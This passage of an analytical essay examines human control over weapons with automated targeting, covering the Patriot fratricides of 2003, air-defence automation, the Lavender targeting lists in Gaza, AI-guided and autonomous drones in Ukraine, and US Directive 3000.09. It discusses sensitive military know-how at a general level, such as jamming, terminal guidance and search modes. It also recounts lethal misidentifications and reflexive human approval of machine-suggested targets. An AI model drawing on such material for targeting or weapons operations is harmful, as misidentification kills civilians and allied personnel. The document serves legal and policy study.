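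A captain with a large staff, not Aegis, chose this target after several minutes, and the computer's information about the aircraft's height was correct. The case is therefore weak evidence against autonomous weapons, but strong evidence against assuming that a human decision is a safeguard in itself. Bode and Watts object to the verdict of "human error" because it draws attention away from the amount of data the crew had to handle under fire. But the captain of the Sides reached the right conclusion from the same data, though without having to manage a gunfight at the same time.

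### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets within a fortnight. The first was a British Tornado returning to a base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* dates the loss to 22 March, or the early hours of 23 March local time, and records the deaths of the pilot and navigator. Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet had not answered the IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired after having about a minute to decide.

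The two governments explained the accident differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators blamed the misidentification on a failure of the jet's transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the Royal Air Force's findings to parliament, agreed that the battery had mistaken the jet for a missile while following its self-defence rules, but said the accident had no single cause. According to FlightGlobal (2004), British investigators named Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. They also suspected a power failure in the IFF equipment, which had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

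The British explanation is more useful for drafting a standard, because transponders will sometimes fail and a rule has to work when they do. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types in use worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, which made a false match more likely. The battery was also operating on its own, so the crew had fewer ways to check what the screen showed. A person approved the shot, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it.

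After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot was killed.

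An army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both incidents had followed their training. Commanders had added a human step as a precaution, but that step started the attack. This formally met one of Article 36's requirements, that a positive human action start the attack, but the person who took the action did not know it would do so.

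These incidents were two of Patriot's eleven engagements in that war. In response, the air force forbade Patriot units to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. Patriot shot down no more friendly jets, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain that permission. The new rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. The danger of this did not become apparent because, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

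Hawley had warned the army in 1992 that automatic operation would cause trouble. But the army trusted Patriot after its apparent success against Iraqi missiles the year before, and went on to reduce its crews' training and experience. Watching an automatic system is in some ways harder than operating a manual one, a problem that a general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator sits through long periods when nothing happens and must then notice, almost at once, that the computer is wrong.

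Bode and Watts report that since 1987 American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials consider the requirement met even when there is little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". After 2003 the army began to teach operators how to question Patriot's classifications, but it did not make their training much longer. Hawley now doubts that any training can make people reliable supervisors of such a system.

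### How practice lowered the standard

Bode and Watts ask whether these failures belong to a wider pattern. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, used by at least 60 states, drawing on manufacturers' brochures, government publications, press reports and think-tank research. For each system they recorded which functions were automatic and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they also recorded its response time and how many targets it could handle at once, as rough indicators of how much was left for a person to do.

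They then examined shootdowns involving four of the systems: Aegis, Patriot, Buk and Tor. A Buk destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and a Tor destroyed Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 over Tehran in 2020, killing 176. According to Iranian officials, the Tor's operator had been warned of incoming cruise missiles and mistook the airliner for one. The operator tried to ask superiors for permission but could not reach them, had about ten seconds to decide, and fired.

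Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have moved crews from controlling air defences to supervising them, and that states have come to see this role as appropriate without debating it. They call this an emerging norm, a shared sense of what is acceptable, and argue that it undermines the talks on autonomous weapons. If diplomats agree that control must be "meaningful" while every navy treats a six-second veto as control, such a veto may come to count as meaningful control.

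The way people describe the weapons is some evidence for this. In 2014 the British government told parliament that a person authorised every weapon release in British operations, including those by the Phalanx gun. Phalanx reacts in seconds, so authorisation can hardly mean much more than switching it to automatic. Even Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions and let a person override them.

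The catalogue is better evidence of what the equipment can do than of how forces use it. Manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate, and rules of engagement are mostly secret, so Bode and Watts cannot tell how often crews select automatic mode. They describe their own entries as indicative. All the cases they studied in detail were disasters, so they cannot show how often supervision fails or how many lives automatic interception has saved. There is good evidence that crews have less to do, but the claim that states have accepted this as the proper standard for other weapons too is an inference. A government could reply that it tolerates a brief veto only because an incoming missile leaves no alternative.

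They propose that the law should require operators to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, to know the situation around them, and to be able to question the computer's choice. Patriot crews in 2003 did not meet most of these conditions. But applying these conditions to every shot would rule out guns such as Phalanx, as the robot arms control committee's conditions would, so this proposal also needs an exception.

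### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of target approval in Gaza is *'Lavender'*, an article by Yuval Abraham that the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published in April 2024. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender, a machine-learning system, gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

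Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then allowed officers to use the lists without examining why the system had chosen each person. One officer said that he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and that he added nothing but a stamp of approval. Aircraft often struck the men at home, where their families were.

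The army denied this account. It said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful.

A person approved each strike, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and a treaty limited to such weapons would not cover it. Lavender is still relevant to them because many people propose human approval as the remedy for autonomy. The evidence about how the approvals worked comes from anonymous officers, and the figure of twenty seconds may not describe every unit or every month. But if the officers are right, an army can obey a rule that requires only human approval without any real scrutiny of the targets. The army's denial does not show that such a rule is enough, because it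 relies on a much stricter duty to examine targets independently.

If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of wrongful deaths. The officers said the errors included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. Most of these people would be men, so checking a target's sex would miss nearly all of them.

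The hurry was also a choice, unlike the Patriot crew's. Reviewing 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish in under two weeks. The army could therefore have checked each name more carefully if it had wanted to, though even ten minutes might be too little to decide whether to kill somebody. The officers said that their superiors kept pressing them for more targets.

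A stricter rule could require reviewers to examine the evidence behind a suggestion and record how many suggestions they reject. Suppose 100 names in a list of 1,000 are wrong. If the reviewers rejected only 10 names, they approved at least 90 wrong ones, and an inspector could work that out without reopening the files. The inspector would need a reliable estimate of the error rate and access to the records. Few armies would give an outsider that access, but their own lawyers could make the calculation.

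### Who trusts the computer

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily "automation bias". The Patriot crews had been trained to trust their system, and the Gaza officers said they had permission to rely on theirs, so neither case shows how people behave without such training or permission.

Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then see a suggestion, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the analyst or system as highly competent or less so.

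People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also influenced their decisions.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on an AI system could make its operators more likely to trust it too much than no course at all, yet such a course could satisfy a standard that required only "training". But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The researchers assigned descriptions of the adviser at random but could not do the same with knowledge of AI, so other differences between the better-informed participants and the rest may explain part of the curve. The result about competence is easier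 to apply to Gaza, where officers knew that a check had found the lists about 90 per cent accurate. It also suggests that the duty to counter automation bias in the United Nations drafts should cover what commanders tell operators about a system's reliability.

### A strict rule with exceptions

If air defence crews cannot deliberate about a missile but intelligence officers can deliberate about a person named as a target, a single rule will be too strict for the crews or too lax for the officers. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) adapts Sharkey's five levels of control and proposes a strict default rule for all weapons. A person would normally have to select the target, or choose it from several that a computer suggested. A lower level of control would be lawful only where states had agreed on a specific exception, based on the weapon's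 mission, where it operates and how it works.

For example, a person might only need to approve the computer's selection in an attack on objectives that planners had already identified. A person might only supervise, with the power to veto, when a system defends occupied sites or vehicles, as Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German MANTIS do. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make no exception for weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement, so the Harpy would remain forbidden.

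Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, reaches a similar position by comparing a frigate's combat system with a tank in a city. The frigate's system could fire by itself and remain under human control if its designers had limited its targets to anti-ship missiles and the crew used that mode only briefly, over open sea. But a person who understands the situation should trigger every shell the tank fires. Sauer argues that shooting down munitions raises no humanitarian concern and protects soldiers' lives. All three writers belong to the robot arms control committee, whose 2014 statement excused Phalanx by calling it less than fully autonomous. Sauer rejects that distinction because engineers do not recognise it. Openly stating an exception for defence against munitions is more honest, and drafters can attach conditions to it.

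States could probably agree on the principle. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that 89 countries operate air defences, all of which would benefit from the exception. The United States already exempts some local defences from parts of its own policy. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that similar exceptions would soften opposition to a treaty. That seems optimistic. Sauer explains that the governments that resist most want weapons that can attack without a radio link, react faster than a remote operator and operate in swarms. These capabilities matter more to them than keeping defences such as Phalanx, and an exception for missile defence would not provide any of them.

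The wording of the exception would be harder to settle. A list of approved weapons would not work, because Patriot shoots at crewed aircraft as well as missiles, and some naval guns can attack small boats. Russia's state arms exporter advertises one such gun for use against troops on shore. States could instead allow automatic fire only at incoming munitions. But Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the F-18 was lost in an engagement with a missile that did not exist. If the exception applied whenever the computer reported a munition, it would have covered both incidents.

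The conditions therefore must be facts that people can establish before they switch to automatic mode, such as whether airliners or friendly jets may be within range, how long the mode will stay on and whether the crew can reach other units. Sauer's frigate on the open sea would meet these conditions, but the Vincennes would not have, because it was under an airliner route. A navy would object that its ships most need automatic protection in places like the Strait of Hormuz, and it could point to the 37 deaths on the Stark. States might settle this by allowing automatic fire only at objects too fast or too low to be airliners, but that would leave ships more exposed to slower threats.

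Amoroso and Tamburrini's default also requires states to negotiate every exception. Anything that states have not agreed to allow stays forbidden, so in a forum that works by consensus, a single government could block an exception that its rival needed. States that own radar-hunting weapons would want an exception for them before joining. If the other states agreed to such demands, the exceptions would grow to cover most of what armed forces already have.

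Other states would also find it hard to check compliance. As Sauer notes, nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on a person. An inquiry can establish which mode a crew selected, as the army's did after the F-18 incident, but usually only after something has gone wrong, and only if the government that owns the weapon cooperates. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose adding duties of transparency and verification, which would require armed forces to disclose settings that most now keep secret.

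Their default would not by itself have prevented what the officers in Gaza described. An officer who picks names from a computer's list meets the second-highest level of control, even if each choice takes only twenty seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini call for training and for displays that show operators why a computer suggests a target, but they consider it more important to settle which decisions a person must make. In Gaza a person already made the decision, but the officers said they were not required to look at the evidence behind it.

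## Drones in Ukraine that attack without a radio link

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a drone's radio link in the last seconds of an attack, so the pilot cannot examine the evidence, as the officers in Gaza could have, or halt the attack, as a Patriot operator can. Russia and Ukraine have both responded with software that completes the attack without the pilot, and both are testing drones that also choose their targets. People therefore have to exercise any control over these drones before they lose the link, and usually before launch.

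### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

The most common strike drones in this war are small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. These "first-person-view" drones need a radio link until impact. The link is weakest at the end, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the ground and near the enemy's jammers. Armies once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by 2024 soldiers had them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official said that, mainly because of jamming, hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent for most units and to as little as 10 per cent for new pilots. The official predicted that drones with AI guidance would hit their targets about 80 per cent of the time.

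An army uses about 250 drones to hit 100 targets at a hit rate of 40 per cent, and 125 at 80 per cent. Pilots who hit with one drone in ten would use 1,000, so the least skilled units have the most to gain from the software.

Engineers call this software "terminal guidance". In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the callsign Mex said after striking what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Video that Russian forces intercepted from another Ukrainian drone shows it staying on its target after the signal fails, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*.

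Some units prefer drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect and which keeps the pilot in control throughout. Bohdan, a pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles on rough ground. But a cable limits a drone's range, and Ukraine also wants to hit supply lines up to 200 kilometres away.

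### Holding a target, finding it again and searching for one

With lock-on, a pilot marks a target on the screen, such as an army truck on a road. The software then tracks the truck and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the picture. Because a person has picked the individual truck, the drone is no more an autonomous weapon than a homing missile is.

Suppose the truck drives into a wood and the camera loses it. A few seconds later a truck comes out on the other side, and the drone attacks it. The software has either found the original truck again or locked onto a different one. The risk of attacking the wrong truck is small if the road was empty and considerable if the truck was in traffic. Norway's military manual, which Sari cites, requires soldiers who lose sight of a person they plan to attack to identify that person again. The rule concerns people, but the reason for it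 applies equally to trucks.

In a search, the operator sets an area and a class of object, such as military trucks along ten kilometres of road, and the software attacks whatever matches. This makes the drone an autonomous weapon, because nobody has marked the particular truck it attacks.

A pilot may not know where lock-on ends and searching begins. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a report for Radio Svoboda, a Ukrainian soldier says the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a square around it before the operator has seen anything. If the link fails before the operator confirms the target and the drone attacks anyway, the software has chosen it. If the operator does confirm it, a person has made the choice, though perhaps with as little thought as the officers in Gaza gave to their targets.

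### What each side has fielded, and who says so

Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by the analyst Kateryna Bondar that Ukraine initially had about 10,000 AI-guided drones, or half a per cent of its purchases, though she cautioned that the true figure might be much higher. She estimated that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones Ukraine bought in 2025, or about a million, but this does not show how many were delivered.

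The same report described AI-guided drones as three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. This cannot be true of every unit if the Ukrainian official's figures are right, since three times 40 per cent is more than 100 per cent. It could be true for new pilots, or where jamming is very heavy. Both claims leave out how often the drone hit the wrong thing, which matters more for the law than how often it hit its target.

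According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use of AI targeting began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on larger, fixed-wing ones. The American-developed Hornet is the best documented of the larger drones. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that drones of this kind fly 30 to 200 kilometres and cost thousands of dollars each to make. It also reports that analysts assessed 130 strikes by these drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military reference works, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

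Dividing one figure by the other would not give a reliable hit rate, because they cover different months, analysts can count only strikes that leave visible evidence, and Hornets may attack things besides trucks. The figures also do not show how many Hornets chose their own targets. RSIS describes such drones as homing in "semi-autonomously", while Janes describes a system for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement.

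Ukraine's defence ministry describes something similar for its long-range drones in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Jammers also block satellite navigation, so these drones compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images. Near the target, the software takes over from manual guidance and analyses live video to identify military equipment. The ministry has an interest in making its weapons sound capable. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, found that AI greatly improved recognition, tracking and navigation, but that the systems typically did not find, select and attack targets independently.

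### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed evidence of a drone choosing its own target comes from a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officers and forensic experts. They examined the wreckage of several Molniya drones and found cameras but no antennas. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals.

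Each drone contained a small Nvidia computer worth a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell the model in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The computer was not encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images it used for navigation and read code that showed which kinds of object it could recognise. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software then picked out a target there, such as a propane tank.

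The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering by radio. The evidence that the software chose the final target is weaker, because it depends on how one side's experts read the code. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first documented civilian deaths of this kind. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, reports that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck with autonomous drones, in what the unit called a test. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza reported, however, that as of August 2026 machine vision was used on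 a large scale only for lock-on.

Autonomy may have had little to do with the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The drone crashed into a wall and its debris killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). If the Ukrainian account is right, a person had also decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes to military action, such as by fuelling army vehicles. Russia could argue that the drone was not autonomous, because the operator chose the station and the software chose only which part of it to hit. The ordinary duties of distinction and precaution would still apply to the operator's choice.

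### Which controls still work without the link

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wants someone to be able to abort every attack quickly. A pilot can't do that once the radio link is lost. This matters little for a small drone that locks onto a tank from two hundred metres away, because it hits within seconds and nobody can recall a shell either. It matters more for a drone that loses contact a hundred kilometres from its target, because it may fly for another hour, and in that time a bus may arrive or the soldiers may leave.

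A person can set other limits in advance, such as the ICRC's limits on area, duration and type of target, and these still work without a radio link. What they must cover depends on how much the software decides.

| | Lock-on | Re-finding | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the object? | The pilot | The pilot, but software decides whether it is the same one | Software |
| Can anyone abort once the link is cut? | No | No | No |
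| Most useful limit to set in advance | A short time from lock-on to impact | Break off after a few seconds, or if similar objects are in view | A small area without civilians, a short time and a narrow class of target |

These limits on area and target type can fail. A drone that finds its position by comparing the ground with stored pictures may stray outside the permitted area when snow or smoke hides the ground, without anyone knowing. A limit on target type depends on image-recognition software. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, warns in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that such software makes mistakes no person would. An enemy can also alter the surroundings to fool the software.

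Defina wants to focus mainly on the user's control while the weapon is in use, "including during a specific attack", and holds that human input at earlier stages cannot replace it. If launching the drone counts as using it, an operator who expects jamming can comply by setting tight limits. But if control has to continue until the strike, a drone that searches for targets without a radio link could not comply.

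### Sari's argument about verification

Sari divides the duty to verify a target, which is part of the duty of precaution, into four parts. The first two are gathering information about the object and assessing how reliable that information is. The third is legal characterisation, a judgement that an object of this kind, in these circumstances, is a military objective. The fourth is individuation, confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the judgement was about.

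NATO's procedure for planned attacks divides this work among many people. Analysts collect intelligence in a file and others test its sources. Headquarters then makes the legal judgement, sometimes weeks before the attack, knowing the target only from the file. Just before firing, the crew must positively identify the target, and only this step connects the file with the actual building or vehicle.

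All four parts can be complete before launch if a person picks the individual target, but not if the weapon has to search for one, because at launch there is no individual object to identify. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the camera will be a launcher or a lorry. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty when activating an autonomous weapon, and that the weapon has to perform the rest.

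The division of work between people and the weapon varies, and Sari compares two model configurations. In the one based on the Harpy, people complete the legal characterisation before launch and set how close a match must be, while the other three parts fall wholly or partly to the weapon. The weapon's share is modest because the signal it matches is what makes the object a target. It also dives as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to track one radar among several.

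The other model starts from the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with a camera and automatic target recognition. In normal use, the pilot assigns each bomb a target. Sari imagines a version that instead searches an area for two classes of object, mobile air defences and self-propelled guns. People still approve the classes, set the required confidence and decide the priorities. But the weapon now recognises objects by learned features of their appearance, which are only a substitute for the facts that matter legally. If it finds several objects, it ranks them, and it must keep tracking the one it chooses until impact. If it also adjusts its target profiles as it learns, it starts to change the classes that people approved.

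A drone that uses a camera to look for trucks is much closer to this model than to the Harpy, because a truck's outline does not show whether an army is using the truck.

Sari holds that the proportionality assessment also cannot be complete at launch, because nobody can estimate the civilian harm from a strike without knowing where the individual target is. An army could have the weapon send its data back to a person, let the software make the assessment, or program the weapon to break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property may be at risk. Jamming rules out the first option, and Sari considers present systems incapable of judging proportionality, so only the third remains. The weapon would then break off many attacks, because even a shed beside the road is usually civilian property.

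Sari nonetheless argues that the ICRC cannot consistently say that machines may never make legal assessments, since some verification must happen after launch and the ICRC accepts that some autonomous weapons are lawful. Other things being equal, people must verify a target if they can do so more reliably than a machine. But if their involvement would destroy the military advantage and the machine is good enough, it may perform all four parts. A unit that sent out a searching drone when it had a cable drone with enough range would therefore have to justify its choice, while a unit attacking a supply road 150 kilometres away could say that no pilot was available to check the target.

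### The case for deciding at launch

Others think a commander can complete the legal assessment in advance by carefully choosing the area and the class of target. The ICRC agrees, provided that the assessment covers every strike the weapon might make. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, holds that planners may be far from the attack in time and place "as long as they define the parameters" and ensure that the weapon has the information to apply them. On this view, if an officer sends a drone to attack tanks along two kilometres of evacuated front line for ten minutes, the officer has made every decision that the law requires of a person, and the drone only carries those decisions out. A junior officer could follow such a rule under fire.

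Sari replies, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), that the ICRC's own paper undermines this. The paper endorses the view that classifying objects in advance would negate the duty to keep validating a target, and it calls for gathering information until the attack begins and, where feasible, during it. Once the weapon is out of contact, only its own sensors and software can gather that information.

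The disagreement matters less when there are fewer civilians in the area. Suppose, with invented figures, that software correctly matches 95 per cent of military trucks and wrongly matches 2 per cent of civilian ones. On a public road with 100 military trucks and 900 civilian ones, it would match 95 military trucks and 18 civilian ones, so about 16 per cent of its matches would be wrong. On a road that an army has nearly closed to civilians, with 900 military trucks and 100 civilian ones, the same software would match 855 military trucks and 2 civilian ones. Choosing the second road would therefore reduce the share of wrong matches to about 0.2 per cent.

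That supports the emphasis on limits set before launch. It also supports Sari's point that the match is part of verification, because a commander who does not know the error rate cannot judge which roads are acceptable. The law does not settle how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while French and Spanish manuals require reasonable certainty. Five correct matches in six would pass the Norwegian test but probably not the French one, so whoever sets the software's threshold is also choosing between legal standards.

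### What a country at war will accept

A rule that required a working link until impact would forbid terminal guidance when the link is lost, which is when it is useful. By the Ukrainian official's figures, an average unit would then need twice as many drones. The rule would also give the enemy another reason to jam, since cutting the link would make the attack unlawful as well as difficult. Ukraine is fighting for survival against a larger army, and it is hard to imagine either its government or Russia's agreeing to such a rule.

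Public debate in Ukraine reflects the same incentives. In *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media presented the country's dilemma as whether ethics is a luxury. According to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Yet his forces are among those developing it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that these incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

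Neither army seems to have gone that far. In the large-scale use that Meduza describes, a person still picks the target. The armies may be showing restraint, but it is equally possible that the software was not good enough to do more, as Bohdan's complaint suggests. Ukraine has a reason for caution over the occupied territories, because the civilians on those roads are mostly Ukrainian, while Russia has no comparable reason over Zaporizhzhia.

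Limits set before launch would restrict Ukraine less than a duty to keep the link, but they would still rule out some of its attacks. Its medium-range drones attack supply vehicles, often far from the front and on roads that civilians may share. If autonomous weapons could attack only tanks, radars and similar objects, and only where there were no civilians, Ukraine could still use lock-on against a truck that a pilot had marked, but it could not send drones to search for trucks on open roads. A government would be much more likely to accept that restriction if its enemy did the same.

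The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia suggests that each side could partly verify how the other uses autonomous drones. A drone with neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable cannot have had a pilot at the end of its flight, and its memory may contain the area it was meant to search and the objects it was built to recognise. Investigators could read this data because the computer was not encrypted, but Russia could easily start encrypting its drones' computers.

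## The United States rule of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a public document issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is an order to the department's own staff, not a law or a treaty. The United States wrote the standard for itself, so it fits American practice and required no negotiation with other states. It is less clear how much the standard demands, or what would stop a later government from weakening it.

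### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A Harpy is autonomous because its crew selects only a kind of radar, while a Ukrainian drone that a pilot has locked onto a truck is semi-autonomous. The boundary depends on what the makers intend. If the drone loses the truck in a wood and attacks a different one that comes out, it probably still counts as semi-autonomous, because its makers meant it to hit the truck the pilot marked.

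The directive does not apply to mines, which the ICRC's definition includes. It also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it presumably would not cover a targeting database such as Lavender. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

Before a weapon enters service, its developers must test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must show that it will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it cannot, it will break off or ask an operator for further input. They must test it again after any software change. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such controls might have saved the F-18 pilot in 2003, since the officer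 who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready status did not expect one to fire.

The limits on time and area resemble the ICRC's, but the commander's intention sets them. Even the Harpy's wide mission would meet this requirement if the weapon stayed within its commander's bounds. The officer would still have to obey the law of war, so whether the mission could go ahead would depend on that law, and the phrase about judgement would add little. The directive also sets no maximum error rate, and leaves an under secretary to establish thresholds for risk and reliability. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

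### The senior review and its exemptions

A new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. At the first stage, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to anything other than the target. Lawyers must also have made a preliminary review. At the second stage, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check for test results, trained operators and a completed legal review. A version with substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings must go through the whole process again. If manufacturers update a drone's software every few weeks, how often it needs new approval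 will depend on which changes officials regard as substantial.

The directive exempts many weapons from this review, though not from testing. The exemptions cover all semi-autonomous weapons, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment. They also cover supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the systems target equipment, not people. Phalanx belongs to this last group. Patriot, which shot down the Tornado and the F-18, presumably does too, so the review would not have covered it.

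In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend drones and unmanned vessels. This exemption is harder to justify. Sauer and other critics of autonomous weapons accept automatic defences partly because they protect soldiers' lives, but a gun on an unmanned boat protects only the boat. The new exemption also does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. The gun may fire only at equipment, but that includes approaching vessels with crews aboard.

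The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to publish it.

Outsiders can hardly tell whether the review has restrained anybody. In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Perhaps no programme had qualified, or officials had granted waivers. Project managers may also have left target selection to a person to avoid the review, in which case the rule worked well. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. The depth of the standard, in Downs and colleagues' sense of how far it changes behaviour, is therefore unknown.

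### Why American lawyers avoid the word "control"

"Control" suggests that somebody steers the weapon or can stop it in flight. People can exercise judgement much earlier, as engineers do when they decide which signals a weapon will match and commanders do when they choose where and when to launch it. A person can also have control without exercising judgement. In a paper for the expert group in 2018, the United States described an operator who controls everything a weapon does, but approves each strike by reflex whenever the computer recommends one. The American objection matters in practice, because this is close to what the Israeli officers said they did in Gaza.

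In a 2019 speech, the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system" and that human control should not be "an end in itself". Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the speech with approval and defends the effects reading of IHL, under which a weapon's use need only comply with the law, whatever the amount of human control. In Jensen's view, the duties of precaution require an analysis that a machine may one day carry out as well as a person or better. The law should therefore require the "best application possible" instead of the "best application humanly possible".

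The ICRC's main textual argument against this view is that the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war addresses some precautions to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. (The United States never ratified that treaty, but Jensen treats these precautions as customary law, which binds all states.) Jensen responds by citing the negotiating records, in which delegates argued about rank. Switzerland, for example, feared that the words would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Jensen reads the phrase as covering every level of command, including whoever orders an autonomous weapon into battle.

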